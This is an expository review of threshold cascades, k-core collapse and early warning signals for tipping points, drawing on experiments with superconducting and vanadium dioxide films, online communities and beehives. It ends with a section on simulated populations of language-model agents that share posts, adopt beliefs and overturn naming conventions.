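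Ecologists usually record which insects visit which flowers, but a visit doesn't show that either species depends on the other. Pollinators may also switch to new plants when their usual ones disappear, whereas pruning assumes fixed links. The collapse in this work comes from the equations, not from observations of a real community failing. The k-core is therefore a hypothesis about ecosystems, with much less evidence behind it than in the other cases.

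### Superconducting films

Gross and colleagues avoided the problem of hidden influences by building the coupling themselves. They stacked two grids of indium oxide, separated by a layer that blocks electric current but lets heat through. Each segment of a grid is superconducting, with no resistance, until it exceeds its own critical temperature or current. It then becomes resistive and gives off heat, which can push segments in the other grid over their limits. Conversely, a segment that becomes superconducting stops giving off heat, which helps others cool down and become superconducting too.

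As the researchers lowered the current, the resistance fell along a square-root curve and then dropped abruptly to zero. When they raised the current again, the films stayed superconducting past the point where the resistance had dropped, so the system had hysteresis. Small grids, which served as a natural control, produced too little heat to couple strongly, and their resistance changed without a jump.

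The team also switched the current suddenly to just below its critical value. The resistance then stayed almost constant for up to thousands of seconds before it collapsed, although the underlying electronic and thermal processes take a millionth of a second or less. The length of this plateau followed both scaling laws expected of a critical cascade.

The measured branching number was below one when the films stayed resistive, one at the critical current, and above one when they collapsed. The researchers calculated it by dividing each change in resistance by the change over the preceding interval of equal length, rather than by counting how many segments each segment triggered. This ratio is one whenever the resistance drifts at a constant rate, whatever the cause, so finding a value near one on a plateau adds little to observing the plateau itself.

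Other processes that slow down in a bottleneck also follow the two square-root laws, so the laws are not specific to networks either. The link between plateau length and grid size is more informative because a simple bottleneck would not produce it.

### Vanadium dioxide

*Interdependent-Network Criticality without a Second Network* (Gotesdyner, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same behaviour in a single film of vanadium dioxide. This material changes from an insulator to a metal at about 340 kelvin, and its resistance falls by a factor of about ten thousand. The researchers cut the film into a lattice 200 micrometres wide and applied a constant voltage. A segment that turns metallic lets more current through, so the lattice heats up and other segments switch.

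At low voltages the resistance fell smoothly as the temperature rose. Above about 5.5 volts it jumped, following a square-root curve as it approached the jump. To study the plateau, the researchers held the temperature steady to within about a thousandth of a degree and suddenly raised the voltage. At 10 volts, a temperature difference of 0.02 degrees extended the plateau from about 3,000 to more than 13,000 seconds. The plateau's duration was inversely proportional to the square root of the distance from the critical temperature.

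The obvious alternative explanation is ordinary overheating, in which heat makes the lattice more conductive, which produces more heat, until the temperature runs away. The researchers found that a simple model of the average temperature reproduces the change from a smooth fall to a jump. They argue that the model cannot explain the behaviour over time, because the plateau lasts far longer than any thermal process in the device and consists of separate switching steps. The steps are stronger evidence than the plateau's length, since a runaway can take arbitrarily long if it starts close enough to its critical point.

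Gotesdyner and colleagues could see individual switching events but not which event had triggered which, so they calculated an "effective" branching number from the factor by which switching activity changes each time the elapsed time doubles. This number passes one when activity stops falling and begins to rise, which in one run happened about 7,150 seconds before the collapse. They have not yet tested how the plateau depends on lattice size, so the more specific of the two scaling laws remains unchecked in this material.

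### What the films test

Neither film follows a k-core rule, because whether a segment switches does not depend on how many of its neighbours are active. In the model that Gotesdyner and colleagues simulated, all segments share one temperature, and each switches when that temperature passes its own critical value. This is close to Granovetter's model, in which everyone observes everyone else. The lattice matters only because it determines how much current flows, and therefore how much heat the segments produce together.

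The films therefore test the part of the theory that doesn't depend on the exact rule. It predicts that if each change makes further changes more likely, a system near its critical point should approach the jump along a square-root curve, stay on a plateau for a time and then collapse. The films provide no evidence about how many neighbours a node needs or which network structures tip most easily.

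### How directly each mechanism was observed

The following table ranks the cases by how directly researchers observed the process that is supposed to cause the jump.

| Case | Observed | Inferred or assumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Superconducting films | Jump, hysteresis, plateau, effect of grid size; coupling built in | Which segment triggers which |
| 2. Vanadium dioxide | Jump, plateau, separate switching steps | Which segment triggers which; effect of lattice size |
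| 3. Neurons | Jump, and how it shrinks as links weaken | Threshold of about 15 inputs; wiring |
| 4. iWiW | Friendships and last logins | Thresholds; influence between friends |
| 5. Friendster | Friendships, at one moment | Thresholds and their rise; number of active users |
| 6. Plants and pollinators | Which species interact | Thresholds; the collapse itself |

The neurons provide the strongest evidence for the narrower claim that nodes respond to a count of active neighbours. Physiologists have measured both a neuron's firing threshold and the contribution of a single input, and these measurements support the rule independently of any fit to the jump. The threshold rule also fits the decline of the two online communities, but the data do not establish that people followed it.

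## What can be seen before the flip

To judge whether a population is about to tip, an observer can track the number of active nodes, examine the nodes that are still inactive, or look for growing fluctuations over time. The theory predicts that each method gives a different amount of warning.

### The total

In the messaging population, seeds of 5, 6, 7 and 8 percent produce final shares of 6.9, 8.9, 11.2 and 13.9 percent of users. A straight line fitted to these points predicts a final share of 23 percent at a seed of 12 percent, but practically everyone joins at that seed.

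The points bend upwards slightly, so the researcher could fit the square-root law instead, although Baxter and colleagues derived it only for seeds close to the tipping seed. Fitting it to the exact shares at seeds of 6, 7 and 8 percent gives an estimate of 10.0 percent for the tipping seed, not far from the true 11.1. But an error of only a tenth of a percentage point in the middle share moves the estimate to 9.1 or 12.5 percent.

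The fit also predicts jumps that don't happen. If a quarter of the population refuse to join, it predicts one at about 13.5 percent, but the share of users rises smoothly at every seed fraction.

### The inactive nodes

The number of critical nodes is also a poor guide, since it hardly changes just before the jump. The branching number is much better because it depends on how the critical nodes are connected. In the messaging population, the branching number is twice the chance that a non-user's non-using contact has exactly one contact on the service.

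A survey could measure this without disturbing anyone. Interviewers would pick non-users at random, follow each one to a random non-using contact, and ask that contact how many of their own contacts use the service. At a seed of 10 percent, 1,000 interviews would give an estimate of about 0.75, with a margin of error of 0.06. The true value at a seed of 11 percent is 0.93.

The researcher can then estimate the tipping seed by extrapolation. Near the tipping seed, the gap between the branching number and one shrinks as the square root of the remaining distance, so the square of the gap falls to zero along a nearly straight line. Extrapolating from the exact values at 8 and 9 percent puts the tipping seed at 10.7 percent. In the population where a quarter refuse, the same calculation gives 15.7 percent, but when the seed reaches that level, the estimate has risen to about 20 percent. The branching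 number in that population peaks at 0.78, short of one, and then falls. An estimate that remains stable as the seed grows is therefore much stronger evidence of a coming flip than a single estimate.

The survey works only if the interviewers know people's thresholds. If they mistook the refusers for ordinary non-users, they would calculate a branching number of one at a seed of about 17 percent, even though the population never jumps.

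Experimenters can also change the state of one node and count how many others change as a result. For k-cores, Choi and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which is to remove a random node from a stable core, let the pruning finish, and repeat. *Dynamics of bootstrap percolation* (2009) reports a proposal to distinguish mixed from continuous transitions by the sizes of the resulting avalanches, which follow a power law at a mixed transition but a truncated distribution at a continuous one. Far from the transition, however, large avalanches are rare for both kinds.

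Such tests become less precise as the seed approaches the tipping point, which is when they matter most. At a seed of 11 percent, triggering one critical node activates 13.7 people on average, but the standard deviation is 36, so even the average of 100 tests has a standard error of 3.6. The tests also push the population closer to tipping, because each person the experimenters recruit is another seed. At 11.1 percent, a population of one million is only about 111 seeds short of the theoretical tipping point.

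### Random observers

Goltsev and Dorogovtsev (2026), in *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks*, propose a measurement that leaves the network alone. They start with ordinary percolation, in the version that deletes random nodes. A random share h of the nodes serve as observers. From each observer, one follows the links and lists every node that can be reached. If S(h) is the share of all nodes that appear on at least one list, the susceptibility is

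$$\chi(h) = \frac{dS}{dh},$$

the number of nodes that each additional observer adds to the lists.

A new observer adds nothing if it lands in a cluster that already has one, and adds the whole cluster otherwise. Summing over clusters gives

$$\chi(h) = \sum_s w_s\, s\,(1-h)^{s-1},$$

where w<sub>s</sub> is the share of all nodes that belong to clusters of s nodes. The giant component almost certainly contains an observer already, so only the small clusters count. These clusters become very large when a giant component is about to appear or has only just survived, so the susceptibility rises on both sides of the transition.

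One example is a random graph with three neighbours per node, which loses its giant component when half the nodes are removed. For this graph, Goltsev and Dorogovtsev's equations give the following susceptibilities.

| Nodes remaining | One observer per 10,000 nodes | One observer per 100 nodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| 49% | 32 | 5.5 |
| 50% (transition) | 72 | 5.4 |

The method needs many observers, but they must be a tiny share of the network. With too many, the signal is nearly flat close to the transition because most large clusters already contain an observer, and with too few it depends mostly on chance. In a finite network, Goltsev and Dorogovtsev average over several random sets of observers. The same approach works for directed networks if one lists every node that can reach an observer or be reached from one.

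The k-core version follows only critical nodes. From the randomly placed observers, one keeps those that belong to the core and have exactly k neighbours in it. From each of these, one follows links through other critical nodes only, and S becomes the share of the core found in this way. Because the sizes of critical clusters follow the power law with exponent 3/2 up to a maximum, the susceptibility is

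$$\chi_k \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{h + C\,(p-p_c)}},$$

where p is the share of nodes remaining, p<sub>c</sub> is the share at which the core collapses, and C is a constant. With very few observers, the signal doubles each time the distance to the collapse falls to a quarter.

The next table gives the behaviour that Goltsev and Dorogovtsev found on each side of four transitions. "Distance" is how far p is from its critical value. The second row is the borderline case, where the jump has just shrunk to zero. The third row describes a single network in which many nodes depend on a partner, as in interdependent networks.

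| Transition | Side without a giant component or core | Side with one | Peak with a share h of observers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous | grows as 1/distance | grows as 1/distance | $h^{-1/2}$ |
| Borderline | grows as 1/distance | grows as 1/distance, half as large | $h^{-2/3}$ |
| Jump, with dependencies | stays finite | grows as 1/√distance | $h^{-1/2}$ |
| **k-core** | **zero** | **grows as 1/√distance** | $h^{-1/2}$ |

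### Why the direction of approach matters

The signal strengthens as a core loses nodes and nears collapse, but there is no signal before a core appears in a network that is gaining links, because critical nodes in this sense exist only inside a core. In a large Erdős–Rényi graph, the susceptibility of the 3-core is zero at a mean degree of 3.34, but at 3.36 the 3-core contains more than a quarter of the nodes.

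In a spreading process, the inactive nodes are the core. Adding seeds brings that core closer to collapse, so its critical clusters grow, and this growth is the warning. Baxter and colleagues found that critical clusters follow the same power law in growth from seeds and in pruning. The power law appears at a different transition in each process, just before the old state ends. The warning also appears when an established service is losing users, because its remaining users form a core.

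A sudden drop can surprise a company that takes the opposite approach, launching the messaging service in one large city after another and giving away fewer free accounts each time. Practically everyone joins with a seed of 15, 12 or 11.2 percent, but only 30 percent of the city joins with a seed of 11 percent. The company would see no sign of the drop in the final number of users in the earlier cities, but it would see one in the time they take to join, which rises from about 15 rounds to 31 and then to about 100.

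The same method works for a network that does not yet have a core. Baxter and colleagues' formula for the duration of pruning gives 29 rounds to strip an Erdős–Rényi graph to nothing when k is three and the mean degree is 3.25, and 87 rounds when the mean degree is 3.34. Someone with a complete map of the links can tell that a core is close to forming by running the pruning and counting the rounds, even though the susceptibility is zero until the core appears.

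These prunings may be long because the network already contains groups that can almost support themselves. Janson and Luczak (2008), in *Asymptotic normality of the k-core in random graphs*, suggest that a new core grows so fast because it absorbs many large subgraphs in which very few nodes lack support. They leave open how these subgraphs are structured.

### What the measurement requires

Once a system has settled, researchers can easily identify critical nodes by counting each node's neighbours in the core. If they have only a map of the links, they must first prune it to find the core, and a missing link can change which nodes survive. In both cases they need to know k, or each node's threshold if thresholds differ. Goltsev and Dorogovtsev calculated the susceptibility for random networks in which every node follows the same known rule.

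In a finite network, the susceptibility reaches a finite peak instead of growing without limit. Goltsev and Dorogovtsev argue that the peak remains a clear signal even when the transition looks smooth. But the peak's position varies from network to network. Janson and Luczak proved that the number of random links at which the 3-core first appears has a standard deviation of about 0.87√n, where n is the number of nodes. For a network of 10,000 nodes, that is about 87 links out of 16,800.

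They also found that the core's size becomes more variable near the transition. The typical variation is of order √n well above the transition and $n^{3/4}$ at the transition, or roughly 1,000 and 30,000 nodes in a network of one million. But this variation is between networks with the same mean degree, so someone watching a single network sees only one of these sizes.

### Fluctuations over time

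The best-known warning signals come from time series. As a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which physicists call critical slowing down. The disturbances therefore accumulate, which raises the variance of the measurements, and successive measurements become more alike, which raises their autocorrelation. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) cites work by Scheffer and colleagues from 2009 among the sources of this idea.

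The simplest model of a system that random shocks push away from its resting state is

$$dX = -\alpha X\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where X is the deviation from rest, α is the rate of recovery and σ dW stands for the shocks. The variance of X is σ²/2α, and the correlation between measurements a time Δ apart is $e^{-\alpha\Delta}$. When a stable state is about to meet an unstable one and vanish, α shrinks as the square root of the remaining distance. Suppose α is initially one per week. If the distance falls to a sixteenth, α falls to a quarter, the variance quadruples, and the correlation between one week and the next rises from 0.37 to 0.78.

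The tipping seed of the messaging population is this kind of meeting point, but a one-way threshold process does not fluctuate once it has settled. Nobody leaves the service, and nobody else has enough contacts on it to join. The number of users therefore stays constant, with zero variance, for any seed below the tipping point, whether 5 percent or 11.1 percent.

A steady supply of small shocks would change this. If 100 random non-users in a population of one million joined independently each month, about 90 others would follow at a seed of 5 percent, 530 at 10 percent and 2,200 at 11 percent. The monthly totals would also fluctuate more, because a few large avalanches would account for much of the growth.

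An observer who could count the new users in each round would also see autocorrelation. Each activation causes on average B more in the next round, where B is the branching number, so a round with unusually many new users tends to be followed by another. With a slow and steady supply of random recruits, the correlation between successive rounds is close to B. It would rise from about 0.3 at a seed of 5 percent to 0.75 at 10 percent and 0.93 at 11 percent. Pruning slows near its transition for the same reason.

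Random noise would also help reveal an approaching flip if nodes could switch back. The active share would then fluctuate around a resting level and recover more slowly near the tipping point, as the classical theory assumes. But the noise could also tip the system early.

### Signals from one snapshot

Long time series are often unavailable, so some researchers look for warning signs in how nodes differ at a single moment. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, shows that the expected variance across nodes is the sum of two parts. One comes from lasting differences between nodes, such as in their number of neighbours, and the other from random fluctuations. Only the second can grow without limit near a tipping point, and only if the shocks excite the critical pattern of fluctuation and that pattern differs between nodes. If all nodes rise and fall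 by the same amount, the variance across them does not change.

In *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026) simulated four kinds of system, including epidemics and species that benefit one another, on 40 networks. When they gradually weakened the links between nodes, the variance often fell as the tipping point approached, rather than rising as a warning signal should, because the lasting differences between nodes shrank.

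Their remedy is to measure each node far from the tipping point and subtract this baseline from its later values. They then tested whether the variance across nodes rose ever more steeply before the tipping point. With baselines, the test succeeded on at least 85 percent of the networks in eight of ten scenarios, and on 60 percent in the worst one. Without them, it succeeded on no more than 20 percent in any scenario with weakening links. The method still performed well when 80 percent of the nodes were unobserved. Subtracting a baseline didn't fix three other common measures: skewness, kurtosis and Moran's I, which measures how closely neighbouring nodes resemble each other. Masuda's theory explains why. Near a tipping point, these three approach values that depend on the network, so neither a rise nor a fall is always a warning.

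These simulated nodes have continuous states and respond to noise. In a threshold process, each node is either on or off, so the variance of the states across nodes is S(1 − S), where S is the active share. The variance therefore adds no information beyond S. A more useful snapshot would record how many active neighbours each inactive node has, as in the survey above.

Researchers often summarise a rising signal with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals one if the signal rises at every step. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, points out that τ can be close to one when the noise merely grows and no tipping point is near. Masuda therefore proposes raising an alarm only if a curve that rises to infinity fits the variance much better than a straight line does, three times in a row.

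In 100 simulations of a system with a tipping point at about 3.08, the method always gave a warning before the system tipped. Its estimates of the tipping point were much less reliable, and those made when the warning came before the control parameter reached 2.4 were far too low. The simulations also provided 100 measurements at each parameter setting, more than most field studies can collect.

### Signals that other variation hides

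Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show how a signal can be present and still go unnoticed. Their observer measures a mixture of two quantities, one that is approaching a tipping point and another that fluctuates steadily for unrelated reasons. The total variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_X^2}{4\sqrt{|\lambda|}} + \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{2\beta},$$

where |λ| is the distance to the tipping point, σ<sub>X</sub> and σ<sub>Y</sub> are the strengths of the two sources of noise in the mixture, and β is the rate at which the unrelated quantity recovers. The first term grows without limit as |λ| shrinks, while the second stays constant.

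Suppose an observer raises the alarm once the variance is 50 percent above its starting value. With no unrelated variation, this happens when the distance to the tipping point has fallen to 44 percent of its initial value. If unrelated variation initially makes up nine tenths of the total, the remaining tenth must grow sixfold, so the alarm comes only when the distance is down to 3 percent. An observer who is unaware of the unrelated variation also underestimates how close the tipping point is.

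When the noise in Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's model itself has memory, the variance rises faster than with memoryless noise, but measurements are also more strongly correlated, so the observer needs a longer record to estimate the variance. The classical signals also require the noise to vary much faster than the system recovers, and the system to recover much faster than outside conditions change. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal is not evidence of safety.

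### Ten beehives

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues tested the classical signals on honey bee colonies in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026). Bees keep a healthy hive close to 35 °C in summer, so temperature is a convenient but indirect measure of a colony's strength. The data came from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and collapsed, and the other five were treated and survived.

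The researchers first examined mathematical models of a colony in which the death rate of foraging bees slowly rises. These models have a tipping point with critical slowing down, although the colony shrinks smoothly to nothing instead of collapsing suddenly. In simulated records of 10,000 days, the signals became statistically significant after about 1,600 days. In one-year records, they rose above the significance level only in brief fluctuations.

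In the real hives, variance and autocorrelation often rose before a collapse, but they also rose in hives that survived. The next table gives the chance that each indicator ranks a randomly chosen collapsing hive as more endangered than a randomly chosen surviving one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
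| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The mean temperature performed best, though only modestly. Proverbio and colleagues then set its alarm level to best separate the collapsing hives from the surviving ones in the same data. With daily averages, the alarm went off in three of the five collapsing hives and all five surviving ones. With the more frequent readings, it went off in all ten. However, the alarms tended to come earlier in the collapsing hives.

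Ten hives are too few for precise scores, and the collapse of a bee colony is not a network cascade. The study is still a fair test of whether an indicator that behaves as the theory predicts is useful in practice, because it included colonies that did not collapse. Results elsewhere have been better. *Early warning signals* (2013) cites experiments that closely matched the predicted signals, but it also warns that other types of transition may produce the opposite patterns.

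### Flips without an approach

All these signals assume that the system moves slowly towards its tipping point. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) lists three ways a system can flip without this slow approach: a large outside shock can push it into another state, a chance fluctuation can carry it there, or conditions can change too quickly for a trend to show.

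The messaging population is vulnerable to the first of these. At a seed of 5 percent, triggering a critical node leads to an average of 1.5 activations, including its own, and every indicator looks normal. Yet one campaign that signs up a random 6.5 percent of the non-seeds would push the population past its tipping point. Measuring the population beforehand could show how large a shock it can absorb, but not whether a shock is coming.

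Chance flips are harder to study because they can seem to have come with a warning. John Drake argued that rising variance and autocorrelation might help forecast them. In reply, Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, simulated 20,000 time series from each of two models and picked out those with an unusually large excursion. Both indicators tended to rise before the excursion, but one of the models has only one stable state, so it can't flip.

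This happens because large excursions are rare but quick. The average wait for one grows exponentially with the square of its size, but its duration grows only with the logarithm of its size. A path that goes so far so quickly moves mostly in one direction, which raises both its variance and its autocorrelation. This rise occurs during the excursion, so it leaves little time to respond.

Testing warning signals on famous historical collapses can mislead researchers, because records chosen for ending in a collapse will include some that show rising variance even though the system collapsed purely by chance. Boettiger and Hastings compare this mistake to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a court confuses the chance of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the chance that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. To find out how often a signal is wrong, researchers also need records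 of systems that did not collapse.

### The cost of false alarms

A more sensitive warning method misses fewer flips but raises more false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) complain that proposed methods rarely come with error rates, and show that these rates can be high for common indicators even under favourable assumptions. Standard significance tests don't solve the problem, because researchers usually calculate the variance in a window that slides along the record, so successive values share most of their data. A test that treats these values as independent will find a significant trend in any sufficiently long record, even when no tipping point is near.

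Boettiger and Hastings recommend fitting two models to the data, one of a system approaching a tipping point and one of a system that is not. Simulating many records from each model then shows how often a given alarm level would miss an approaching tipping point and how often it would give a false alarm.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how rare flips are and what they cost. Suppose ten out of 1,000 populations are about to tip, and a test detects 80 percent of these but flags 10 percent of the others. The test raises eight correct alarms and 99 false ones. Even if intervention always works, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if a flip costs more than 13 times as much as an intervention.

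## Threshold dynamics in populations of AI agents

Researchers can measure the threshold of an agent built on a large language model. They describe a situation in a prompt and repeatedly ask the model what it would do, to estimate how likely each answer is. The equivalent thresholds for users of Friendster and iWiW, meaning how many friends each user had to lose before leaving, are unknown.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Fabian Baumann and Michele Starnini simulated networks of 1,000 agents in which a random fraction started by sharing a political post. Every other agent decided whether to share the post once one of its contacts had. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, showed it the post, and stated how many of the accounts it followed supported it. The agent answered yes or no.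 If it declined, it decided again each time another contact shared the post. Once an agent had shared the post, it could not take it back.

All the agents ran on mistral:7b, a small open-weight model. The four posts were about limiting migration, stopping migration, defunding the police and the right to own a gun. Two of the networks were Erdős–Rényi graphs with mean degrees of two and five. The third was a Barabási–Albert network with a mean degree close to six. In this type of network, each new node links to three existing ones and is more likely to link to well-connected nodes, so hubs develop. In total, the researchers ran about 14,000 cascades in which the language model made every decision.

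### How a single agent responds

Baumann and Starnini also measured how a single agent responds outside any network. For each post and each of 147 different degrees up to 155, they asked the model 200 times about every possible number of sharing contacts. This took about two million queries per post.

The agents' behavior fell between a count rule and a fraction rule. An agent shared at most 1 percent of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once six or seven of them had, while an agent with 152 contacts needed between 12 and 18. The number needed therefore rises with the degree, but much more slowly than the degree does.

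The content of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent's probability of sharing it was 82 percent for the gun post and at most 23 percent for each of the other three. Agents with many contacts responded similarly to all four posts.

### From a measured response to a tipping seed

Let s(m, d) be the probability that an agent with d contacts says yes when m of them have shared. The agent decides once at each number of sharing contacts, so the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

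$$H(m,d) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl[1 - s(j,d)\bigr].$$

H(m, d) is also the chance that the agent's hidden threshold, described near the start of the report, is m or less.

The next step is to put H into the self-consistency equation in place of a fixed threshold:

$$Z = f + (1-f)\sum_d \frac{d\,P(d)}{c}\sum_{m=0}^{d-1} P(m \text{ of } d-1 \text{ neighbours active})\,H(m,d).$$

As before, the smallest solution gives the outcome. The calculation can be repeated for a new network without further queries, as long as the measurement covers the degrees that occur in it.

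For example, suppose every agent has four contacts and says yes with a probability of 10 percent when one of them has shared, 50 percent when two have, 90 percent when three have and 100 percent when all four have. Its hidden threshold is then one with a probability of 10 percent, two with 45 percent, three with 40.5 percent and four with 4.5 percent. Solving the equation shows that the final share of sharers rises smoothly with the seed. If the probabilities of saying yes are instead 1, 90, 100 and 100 percent, nearly nine agents in ten have a threshold of two, and the final share jumps from 39 to 100 percent when the seed reaches 12.3 percent.

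The next table gives the seed at which at least half of the agents end up sharing, as calculated from the measured responses.

| Post | Random network, mean degree 2 | Random network, mean degree 5 | Network with hubs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Limit migration | 21.4% (no jump) | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Defund the police | 18.7% (no jump) | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Stop migration | above 30% (no jump) | 21.1% | 13.3% |

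All four posts jump on the denser random network and on the network with hubs. On the sparse network, only the gun post jumps, to a final share of about 73 percent, while the other three spread smoothly.

The gun post is different because an agent with few contacts will often share it after just one contact has. When hardly anyone has shared yet, each new sharer on the sparse network leads on average to 0.79 more sharers for the gun post, but only 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts. Agents with two or three contacts account for 0.71 of the 0.79. Because 0.79 is below one, a tiny seed does not spread far, but a seed of 1.6 percent does.

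The predictions were close to the full simulation results. On the denser random network, the seed at which half of the agents shared ranged from 5.9 to 20.6 percent across the posts, compared with predictions of 5.8 to 21.1 percent. On the network with hubs, it ranged from 5.6 to 14.7 percent, compared with predictions of 4.4 to 13.3 percent. But on the sparse network, the gun post needed a seed of about 3 percent, almost twice the predicted 1.6 percent. Baumann and Starnini attribute such deviations near the tipping point to the small size of the networks. A seed of 1.6 percent is only 16 of 1,000 agents, so chance strongly affects whether a cascade occurs.

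### Ignoring the number of contacts

Assuming that only the fraction of sharing contacts matters avoids the work of measuring every combination of m and d, but it can make the predicted tipping seed too low. Baumann and Starnini tested this shortcut by averaging the measured responses over all the degrees in a network and giving every agent the average. On the network with hubs, the predicted tipping seed fell to 1 percent or less, when it should have been between 4 and 13 percent.

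The average gave every degree in the network the same weight. Agents with ten or more contacts make up 11 percent of this network but accounted for 94 percent of the weight. They share when a smaller fraction of their contacts has shared, so the average greatly overestimated how willing typical agents are to share. For the gun post on the sparse network, it underestimated their willingness. It gave an agent with one sharing contact out of three a 45 percent chance of sharing instead of 82 percent, and so failed to predict the cascade.

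Weighting each degree by its share of link-ends nearly halves the average error, but increases the error in three of the twelve combinations of post and network. Measuring the response in one large group works even worse. If every agent responds to a given fraction of its contacts as an agent with 155 contacts does, every network tips at a seed of 0.5 percent, the smallest considered. If every agent instead responds to a given number of its contacts as that agent does, the post hardly spreads beyond the seeds.

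The error from averaging is zero when all agents have the same degree. On networks with a mean degree of seven, it grew as the degrees became more unequal, until the predicted final share was wrong by 17 to 30 percentage points on average. The factor 1/(1 − B) also amplifies errors in the response near the tipping point.

### What the agreement does and does not test

The close match between prediction and simulation is less surprising given that each prompt contains only the post and two numbers, and the model answers each prompt independently. The measured response therefore captures everything that could affect an agent's decision, apart from sampling error. The experiment tests the measurement and the random-network theory, but not whether the method works for agents given more information about their situation.

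The post on defunding the police spread slightly earlier than predicted, and on both random networks the result was closer to the prediction from the averaged response. This mismatch is hard to explain because identical prompts should produce identical behaviour. The cause must be either sampling error or an unnoticed difference between the two sets of queries. When the model refused to take a position five times in a row, a coin toss decided whether it shared the post. The measurement and the simulations both used this rule, so it does not bias the prediction, but some of the sharing may reflect the coin toss more than the model.

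The results come from one small model, one prompt and four posts, on artificial networks with few short loops. The agents never withdraw a post and have no memory. Memory would invalidate the formula for H, which multiplies probabilities and so requires each decision to be independent of earlier ones. An agent that remembers declining twice may be more likely to decline again.

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told agents running on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, another small model, how many of their ten peers believed a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. The probability that an agent believed the forecast rose along an S-shaped curve as the number of believing peers increased. For a plausible forecast, it passed 50 percent with three believing peers if they were experts, but took more than nine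 if they were unreliable. Agents instructed to be credulous followed a single peer, and agents instructed to be sceptical never changed their minds.

Banerjee and Moghaddas then let 30 agents influence one another. Near the transition, either most agents adopted the belief or few did. The belief spread further when an agent's neighbours were often neighbours of each other, reaching an average of 67 percent of agents instead of 43 percent. When agents could also abandon the belief, a consensus survived after the permanent believers who had helped create it were gone, which is the hysteresis that threshold models predict.

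Thirty agents are too few to distinguish a jump from a steep rise. The simulation also converts each agent's fraction of believing neighbours into a number out of ten. This is the assumption that failed for Baumann and Starnini, although it matters less when degrees are similar. Undecided agents get a new chance at every step, even if nothing around them has changed, so the final share depends partly on how long the simulation runs, and the hidden-threshold formula does not apply.

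### Overturning a convention

A committed minority can also overturn what a population has already agreed on. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied this with the naming game in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. Two linked agents each choose one of two words, and succeed if they choose the same one. Each agent bases its choice on its last five interactions. To simulate 10,000 agents, the researchers drew the choices from probabilities that an earlier study had extracted from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, instead of querying a language model each time.

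The population starts out agreeing on one word, except for some committed agents who always use the other. The critical share is the smallest share of committed agents that converts the population in at least half of the runs. On the most unequal network, the median critical share was 3 percent when the committed agents were the best connected, 16 percent when they were chosen at random, and 35 percent when they were the least connected.

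These three medians may reflect a single quantity, the share of all link-ends that the committed agents hold. Based on the network's degree distribution, the best-connected 2.6 percent of agents (the unrounded median) hold about 16 percent of link-ends, as do a random 16 percent and the least-connected 35 percent. If all links are equally active, the committed agents take part in the same share of conversations in each case. On a network with more equal degrees, the medians were 6, 13 and 15 percent, and the same calculation gives about 13 percent of link-ends for all three. Hubs may therefore be effective mainly because they talk more often.

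Thresholds varied widely around these medians, depending on the model and the word. In some cases the established convention collapsed without any committed agents, and in others practically every agent had to be committed. The network's effect also depended on the model. To displace the word that a population preferred, randomly chosen committed agents typically had to make up 29 percent of a fully connected Phi-4 population, but only 13 percent when each agent had four neighbours. For Llama, the same change of network raised the figure from 24 to 31 percent.

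The naming game has a critical share, but it differs from bootstrap percolation in several ways. Agents can switch back, so the order of interactions can affect the outcome. They meet one neighbour at a time and respond to what they remember rather than to how many neighbours use a word. A single committed neighbour could fill an agent's memory by meeting it five times in a row, whereas in bootstrap percolation a neighbour counts only once. Choices are also partly random, so a population may flip by chance if the game goes on long enough.

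The outcome also depends on whether agents keep the same neighbours, not only on their degrees. For the words "young" and "old", Passaro and colleagues found that Llama agents never reached a consensus when everyone could meet everyone, but always did on a random network with four fixed neighbours each. The agents failed again when they still had four links each but the links were reshuffled before every interaction. An equation that uses only the degrees would give the same result with or without reshuffling.

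### Does the structure of agent societies suppress jumps?

In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.4 million posts and 3.2 million comments from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that launched in January 2026. They found that a few very active agents dominate the discussions, and they argue that this structure suppresses the group reinforcement that sudden contagion requires.

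The data are good evidence of unequal participation, but the researchers did not track any norm as it spread on Moltbook. Their evidence about contagion comes mainly from simulations of 100 agents that follow coded rules. When agents meet in pairs, an adopter has a 5 percent chance of persuading the other agent. When they meet in groups of three, an agent adopts the norm only if both others have. With a 5 percent seed, the norm reached 91 percent of agents in pairs but fewer than 2 percent in groups. With a 15 percent seed, it reached 97 percent in groups.

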